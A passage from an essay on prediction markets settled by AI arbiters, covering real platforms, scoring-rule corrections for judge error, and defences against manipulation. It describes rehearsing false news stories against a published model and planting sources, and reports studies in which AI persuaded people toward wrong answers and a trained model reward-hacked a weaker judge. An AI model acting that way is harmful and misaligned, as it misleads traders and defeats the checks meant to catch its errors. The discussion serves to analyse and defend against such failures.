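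When an outside event will settle the market, the model instead judges how much evidence is worth. It makes a forecast before and after reading the evidence, and values the evidence by how much the forecast changes. The adversary's reward in "AI safety via market making" is similar, and both methods can give a larger reward for evidence revealed in misleading pieces. The damage here is limited because the evidence does not affect how the market settles.

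### AI settlement in use

Two of the four researchers behind the evidence market work at Gensyn, a company that opened an exchange called Delphi in April 2026. Delphi already uses AI to settle all its markets. Anyone can create a market there and choose the model that will settle it, according to Gaspar's *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, an article for the trading firm FalconX.

One option is a hosted model such as Claude, which can search the web itself but may give a different answer if run again. The other is a model that runs in Gensyn's software and produces the same output on any computer. With the second option, the market's creator collects data from the sources named in the rules, adds them to the published instructions and runs the model. Anyone can repeat the calculation from a receipt. The receipt proves that the model gave this answer to this input, but not that the creator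 supplied accurate data.

The creator has 24 hours after the close to settle the market. If the creator misses the deadline, everyone receives the closing price of their shares. A creator who held yes shares could exploit this by letting the deadline pass. If those shares closed at 60 cents and the answer turned out to be no, settling would make them worthless, while doing nothing would pay 60 cents each.

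UMA's OOTruthBot tool answers market questions for about half a cent each, so answering all of the roughly 159,000 proposals in Polymarket's blockchain records would cost about $800. Kota puts the tool's accuracy at about 78 percent in one place and about 90 percent in another. The tool can answer "too early" when it lacks evidence.

Kalshi's staff still decide the outcomes of its markets. According to *Kalshi's record $18B month was powered by a secret AI named Harrison*, the company uses an AI tool to look for gaps in the wording of contracts before it lists them. Chainlink's *OracleX* describes a prototype in which AI settles every market.

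### The case for a fixed, published model

The political economist Andrew Hall makes the case for AI arbiters in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. (The venture capital firm behind a16z crypto has invested in Kalshi.) Under his proposal, the creator of a market would record the exact model, its instructions and its permitted sources on a blockchain before trading starts. Traders who disliked these terms could stay away. Nobody could bribe the model, and it would have no bets on the outcome.

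The best argument for this design may be that traders can test the arbiter. Before the Strategy dispute, nobody could have got a binding answer from UMA's token holders on whether a sale counts if the company discloses it a day after the deadline. If the arbiter had been a published model, a trader could have tested it on that case before buying a share.

This works only if the model answers the same way each time. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* gives inconsistency as its main objection to Hall's proposal. In the test by Wen and colleagues, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96 percent of the disputed markets, but GPT-4o did so for only 64 percent. Gensyn's software solves this problem for models that people can run themselves. For a hosted model, traders depend on its owner to keep the same version available, which is hard to count on for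 a market that lasts ten years.

A fixed model also can't repair a bad rule. Hall describes a bet on when a US government shutdown would end, whose rules relied on a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, and people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. A model that followed the rules would have reached the same verdict.

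### Rehearsing against the arbiter

Attackers can test a published model too. Someone could write a thousand versions of a false news story, try them all on the model in private and plant the one that works. Human voters may be just as easy to fool, but nobody could test that many versions on them without being noticed.

Hall answers the more general complaint that models make mistakes by saying that traders can learn a model's tendencies and allow for them: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This is a good reply to traders who worry about unfair surprises, but a poor one to anyone using the price to forecast the event, because the price then also reflects the model's tendencies. It also doesn't help against attackers, who benefit from predictability.

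A platform could name several models in advance and pick one at random after trading closes, much as an operator can keep a judge's identity secret. An attacker would then have to fool most of the models to be reasonably sure of winning. But a false story that fools one model may also fool others that fail on the same questions.

### Planted and mistaken news

An attacker who can change what the model reads may not need to fool its reasoning. Hall mentions a bet on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which somebody allegedly edited to win. He argues that planting a story in a major newspaper is difficult and expensive, and that a market should draw on several independent sources. Tampering with a model's training data would be harder still, since an attacker would have to do it long before the market existed.

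Those defences seem adequate for small markets, but for a contract as large as the one on peace with Iran, an attacker could afford to spend a great deal. Kota did not test planted evidence and points out that one false source would reach all three models. A split vote would send the case to a person, but if the source misled all three models, nobody would review it.

News can also be wrong without an attacker, as when ten websites repeat one news agency's mistake. Requiring a primary source, such as the text of a signed agreement, would help where one exists.

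### Traders who share the arbiter's mistakes

Many traders also use language models. Suppose a bill has become law, but the arbiter will answer no because its sources do not confirm it, as in the Medicaid question. Traders who run the same model on the same sources get the same answer and sell yes shares. A trader who knows the bill was signed buys them and loses her money. The price ends near zero and the verdict is no, so anyone who later compares prices with verdicts will count this market as accurate.

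With a different arbiter, the traders who relied on that model would have lost money and had a reason to look for the mistake. Choosing a model from another developer helps only partly, since DeepSeek's and Llama's errors overlap. Comparing the arbiter's answer with the market price, as OOTruthBot does with Polymarket's live prices, is not an independent check if similar models set the price.

Rahman and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when AI systems write the news, trade on it and use it to settle markets. A false report can settle a market this way without anyone lying or holding a large position. For example, an automated article might wrongly report that two countries have signed a deal. Trading programs read it and push the price of a yes share to 95 cents. A second automated article reports that traders consider the deal practically certain, and the AI arbiter finds both articles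 and rules yes.

A platform could tell its arbiter to ignore articles that cite market prices, but it could not always trace where a claim came from. A random audit by people would be a sounder check if they used sources the models had not seen. The audit could then reveal mistakes that the traders and the arbiter share.

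## Does a fallible arbiter limit how truthful a market can be?

A price can be wrong even when traders know better than the arbiter. Suppose they all know that a claim is false, but they have followed the arbiter's rulings for years and are sure she will accept it. A yes share will pay a dollar, so they buy yes at any price below that. A trader who sells because the claim is false will lose money.

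The argument for a limit generalises this case and concludes that no market can be more truthful than its arbiter. A market that pays people for predicting verdicts also pays them for predicting wrong ones. More traders and better evidence bring the price closer to the probability of a yes verdict, and once traders know enough about the judge, the price matches the verdict before it is announced.

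But someone who knows how often the judge errs may still be able to work back from a distorted price to what traders believe about the claim. Similarly, someone who knows that a thermometer always reads two degrees too high can subtract two degrees to get the right temperature.

### Working back from the price

Let p be the probability traders give to the claim being true. Let a be the chance that the judge says yes when the answer is no, and b the chance that she says no when it is yes. (In this section, b is an error rate and not the size of the stakes.) In this notation, the earlier formula for the ideal price q, the probability of a yes verdict, becomes

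q = a + (1 − a − b) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b).

For the earlier arbiter with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, this converts the price of 72.5 cents back into the traders' 90 percent confidence in the claim.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers. It credits Rogan and Gladen, who showed in 1978 how to estimate the true frequency of a condition from the results of an imperfect test.

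The correction works only if the judge's errors are unrelated to anything traders know about the claim, apart from whether it is true. It also becomes less precise as the judge gets worse. A one-cent error in the price shifts the estimate of p by 2.5 percentage points if a and b are both 0.3, and by 10 points if both are 0.45. If a and b add up to 1, the judge says yes equally often to true and false claims, and the price contains no information about the answer.

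### Paying traders as if the truth were known

Instead of correcting the price afterwards, the operator can correct the payment. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how, and later developed the idea with Wang. Let S(yes) be what a trader should receive under a proper scoring rule if the answer is yes, and S(no) what she should receive if it is no. A *surrogate scoring rule* pays

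[(1 − a) × S(yes) − b × S(no)]/(1 − a − b) after a yes verdict, and

[(1 − b) × S(no) − a × S(yes)]/(1 − a − b) after a no verdict.

A trader who moves a market from 50 to 80 percent with stakes of 100 dollars should gain 47.00 dollars if the claim is true and lose 91.63 if it is false. If the judge errs 30 percent of the time in both directions, the surrogate rule pays her 150.97 dollars after a yes verdict and charges her 195.60 after a no. A true claim gets a yes verdict 70 percent of the time, so she still gains 47.00 dollars on average if the claim is true. By the same calculation, she loses 91.63 on average if it is false. She therefore does best by reporting how likely she thinks the claim is to be true, and anyone can read the price as that probability without correcting for the judge's errors.

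The drawback is that her largest possible loss has more than doubled. With a judge who errs 45 percent of the time, it would be about 715 dollars for the same trade. The sponsor's risk also grows. In an ordinary yes/no market with these stakes, the sponsor can lose at most 69.31 dollars, but with the first judge, a trader who moves the price from 50 to 99 percent would collect about 413 dollars after a yes verdict. The logarithmic rule sets no limit on this payment as the price approaches 100 percent, so a sponsor would do better to use a scoring rule with bounded payments, such as one based on the squared error.

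Liu and Chen tested a version of their method on seven sets of human judgements. Its scores ranked people much as scores based on the true answers did. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes an attempt to use surrogate scores for forecasts about published scientific claims that nobody would retest. The organisers reported that the remaining difficulty was finding a stand-in for the truth with known error rates. They also could not confirm that the forecasters with the highest scores were the best.

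### Finding out how often the judge errs

We can estimate a and b by having the judge rule on claims with known answers, without telling her which ones they are. If she accepts 15 of 50 false claims, a is about 30 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this method for AI judges. With only 50 claims, the estimate could easily be 6 points off, but a larger sample would reduce the error.

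It is harder to ensure that the test claims resemble the ones in the market. The test claims usually have known answers because somebody managed to settle them, and the judge may do worse on claims that nobody has settled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much error rates can vary even within one subject. Fiedler had the language model Mistral Large mark biology answers written by two other models. The quantity 1 − a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, so the second set of marks was almost worthless. In one comparison, using the error rates from one model's answers to correct the marks for both made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence.

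Liu and Chen also found a way to estimate error rates without any known answers, using how often several judges agree. Suppose 60 percent of a large set of claims are true, and judges accept 90 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. A single judge says yes to 62 percent of the claims, two judges both say yes to 50.2 percent, and three all say yes to 44.1 percent. Someone who sees only these last three figures can solve three equations to recover the share of claims that are true and the rates at which judges accept true and false claims, provided they also know whether more than half of the claims are true. Without knowing that, the figures would fit equally well if 40 percent of the claims were true and the judges usually got the answer backwards.

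The proof assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. If they all share a misconception, they always agree, and the method treats them as infallible.

### Two judges who are right 70 percent of the time

Two hypothetical judges each get 70 percent of questions right, and traders know all the correct answers. The first judge has a 30 percent chance of getting any question wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which ones she will miss. Traders know that the second judge is always wrong about nutrition, the subject of 30 percent of the questions, and always right about everything else.

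| Claim | Price with the first judge | Price with the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| True, not about nutrition | $0.70 | $1.00 |
| False, not about nutrition | $0.30 | $0 |
| True, about nutrition | $0.70 | $0 |
| False, about nutrition | $0.30 | $1.00 |

With the first judge, the correction turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of 100 percent and a price of 30 cents into zero. The corrected prices give the right answer to every question even though the judge gets three in ten wrong, so the simple argument for a limit fails. With the second judge, prices match the verdicts, and the market is right 70 percent of the time.

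Applying the correction to the second judge's prices would give probabilities of 175 percent and minus 75 percent. These impossible figures show that his errors are not random. But when traders are less certain, the correction can hide the problem. If they think a nutrition claim is 65 percent likely to be true, its price is 35 cents, which the formula turns into 12.5 percent. That looks like a reasonable forecast, but it implies that the claim is probably false when traders think it is probably true.

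Someone who knows about the second judge's problem with nutrition can reverse those prices. His errors therefore mislead only people who know less about him than the traders do. That probably includes most people who look up a price to learn the answer.

Real judges presumably make both kinds of error. Suppose a third judge is right on 85 percent of ordinary questions but only 10 percent of difficult ones, and a fifth of all questions are difficult. This judge is also right 70 percent of the time overall. If traders know the answers, true ordinary claims trade at 85 cents and false ones at 15, while true difficult claims trade at 10 cents and false ones at 90. A reader who believes every claim priced above 50 cents and disbelieves the rest is right 80 percent of the time, which is better than the judge.

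A market can be less accurate than its judge. If a judge gets 40 percent of some class of questions right, well-informed traders will price every true claim in that class at 40 cents and every false one at 60. A reader who takes a price above 50 cents to mean that a claim is true, and a price below 50 to mean that it is false, will then be wrong about all of them. The market's accuracy is limited by the number of questions on which traders expect the judge to be wrong more often than right, and the judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that number.

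### Do judges err at random?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, October 2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise. People with a false general belief were more likely to accept specific false claims that fitted it. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed may believe that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. A trader who knew what a judge believed about supersonic aircraft could predict several of the judge's mistakes.

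Professional judges have predictable weaknesses too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions in court, lists experiments in which magistrates or jurors favoured evidence for what they already believed, let an irrelevant number influence their decision, or treated outsiders differently.

AI judges also err in patterns. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models, roughly 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. The formula can handle this imbalance because it has separate rates for the two kinds of error. But the correct answers these judges rejected were concentrated in competition mathematics and general reasoning, and some of the mathematical solutions used unusual notation. A trader could therefore learn which correct answers the judges are likely to reject.

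Using several AI judges may not help much, because they share many of their mistakes, as Kota's test on Kalshi questions also suggested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which one automated judge was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models repeated the mistake in 82 of them.

### Errors that somebody causes

A judge's error rate also depends on who has been talking to the judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported on nearly 19,000 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade somebody. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policy issues and were paid to research them in advance. The AI systems still shifted people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment,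 AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems seem to have won by making more factual claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

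Those conversations were about political opinions, so they don't show how often AI can cause a wrong verdict. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to quiz questions with two choices. Each quiz taker chatted with a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their chat partner tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People chose the wrong answer 11 percent of the time when Claude argued for the right one, and 46 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. When human persuaders argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 35 percent of the time.

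The quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful and had money at stake, yet their error rate still varied roughly fourfold depending on which side Claude took. An operator who measured a and b with a helpful adviser present would badly underestimate the errors of a judge whom traders are lobbying. Quiz takers who followed Claude became more resistant over repeated questions, which favours an experienced judge over a new one, although traders also know an experienced judge's habits better.

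An arbiter can be deceived without anyone intending it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model approved its solutions. The judge approved more and more of the solutions, but after a while fewer of them were correct. Each reward was the average of eight separate verdicts on the same solution, which evens out much of the judge's randomness. The model had learned to exploit mistakes that the judge made consistently.

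Kenton and colleagues could detect this because the problems had known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy. They also cite Jiaxin Wen and co-authors, who found that training on human approval can reward convincing answers that contain factual errors. A market creates a similar pressure, since traders profit from finding a judge's consistent mistakes and from causing new ones, though random errors have no pattern for them to find.

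### A judge who sees the price

The market price can influence the judge. Suppose she would have a 60 percent chance of saying yes without seeing the price, but gives the price as much weight as her own opinion when she does see it. A price of 80 percent would then raise her chance of saying yes to 70 percent.

An accurate price still exists, because when the price is 60 percent, the judge's chance of saying yes is also 60 percent. But a trader who finds the market at 50 percent can expect to earn more by pushing the price past 60. With stakes of 100 dollars, she would expect to earn 2 dollars by moving it to 60. If she moves it to 82, the chance of a yes verdict becomes 71 percent, and she expects to earn 5.50 dollars without knowing anything more about the question. The next trader could then expect to earn about 24 dollars by pushing the price down to 40, so the advantage goes to whoever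 trades last before the judge looks at the price.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains that proper scoring rules pay more on average when the outcome is easier to predict, so a forecaster who can influence the outcome gains by making it more certain. If the judge copied the market price, any price would be correct by definition, and the market would be self-resolving, but without the protection of a random stopping time.

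Hudson proposes scoring each forecaster relative to the others. If one of them makes the outcome more predictable, everyone's score rises by the same amount, so nobody gains an advantage. He proves that this removes the incentive to manipulate a decision-maker who uses forecasts to choose between actions. His main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and it doesn't cover someone with a separate bet on the outcome. Traders who disagree, or who already own shares, could still gain from swaying a judge.

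Hiding the price from the judge is simpler, as the organisers did when Elizabeth Van Nostrand evaluated claims from a history book. This is difficult with a public market, and it deprives the judge of useful information if the traders know more than she does. The first judge in the table above could get every answer right by looking at the price and applying the correction. But if traders expected her to do that, they would be predicting how she reads the price, and the error rates behind the correction would no longer apply.

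### Giving the judge better arguments

One way past the limit is to improve the judge's understanding before she rules. In Hubinger's "AI safety via market making", for instance, a model earns rewards for arguments that change the judge's expected opinion. If traders know that someone will point out a mistake and that the judge will understand the correction, they stop pricing in the mistake. This removes errors caused by missing evidence or an overlooked step in reasoning.

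The human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues benefited from debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Accuracy did not change significantly among judges who talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong claim half the time (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). Even after hearing both sides, judges in the debates still chose the wrong claim 42 percent of the time.

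Debate helped language models less consistently as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found that critics mainly reduce how often judges accept wrong solutions, the rate a in the formula. In the three pairs of models where a critic helped, this rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when judges heard only from the model that had proposed the solution. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions, b, stayed about the same.

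A critic can also protect a judge from a model that is learning to exploit it. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge could still tell good solutions from bad ones for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for sound explanations.

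Arguments don't remove errors that even the best available correction misses, and persuasive people or models can cause new ones. Having several judges discuss the case doesn't reliably solve this. When Carro and colleagues set up panels of similar judges, outnumbered members who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered members who were wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels. Among the methods that used several human judges, a vote weighted by confidence worked best and raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

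### Using a better judge later or less often

An operator can also pay traders based on a more careful judge's ruling. With a random audit, for example, traders ignore mistakes that only a cheaper judge would make. Waiting ten years for a judge with better evidence has the same effect, but it ties up traders' money.

Even a careful judge makes errors, and each one costs traders more because rare judgments require larger stakes. In the earlier example of a 2 percent audit, an honest trader who is right about a claim could lose 500 dollars instead of 10 if the judge errs. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a similar problem with people who report their own competence and face occasional checks. Large penalties for exaggeration work if the checks are always right, but honest people sometimes fail noisy checks, so the paper replaces fixed penalties with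 scoring rules that reward honesty on average.

A market operator can also use a careful judge to measure how often a quick one errs. Suppose the quick judge rules on 2,000 questions and the careful judge examines 200 of them at random. The operator can compare their verdicts on those 200, estimate the quick judge's error rates and use them to correct all 2,000 prices. The corrected prices estimate what traders think the careful judge would say, as long as the quick judge's remaining errors are random.

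Sorting the 200 audited questions by subject could expose a judge who is always wrong about nutrition. It would work less well for narrow weaknesses, because 40 subjects would leave only five questions in each. The operator also has to think of the right categories. Sorting by subject could miss, for example, that the quick judge trusts any claim with a precise number in it, which traders may have noticed.

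### Doing without a judge

Self-resolving markets and other forms of peer prediction have no judge who could make mistakes or be bribed or persuaded. Errors that participants share still remain, because answers aren't checked against anything outside the group.

Liu and Chen estimate error rates from agreement between answers, but even their method needs someone to supply whether most of the claims are true. They use it to pay people for their reports without a judge. For each report, the operator takes another person's answer to the same question as an imperfect stand-in for the truth, estimates how often such answers are wrong, and applies the surrogate scoring rule. With enough people and questions, honesty is the best choice even if the others are careless or dishonest, provided their answers still contain some information about the truth.

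The guarantee also assumes that each person follows the same strategy on every question. Liu and Chen prove that if people may be honest on some questions but not others, no scheme that lacks the true answers can make honesty strictly the best choice whatever everyone else does. The peer prediction method that Qiu and colleagues tested on language models doesn't avoid this problem, because it guarantees honesty only if the other participants are honest too. For example, a group that answers truthfully about engineering but repeats a party line about politics is as hard to correct as the judge who is always wrong about nutrition.
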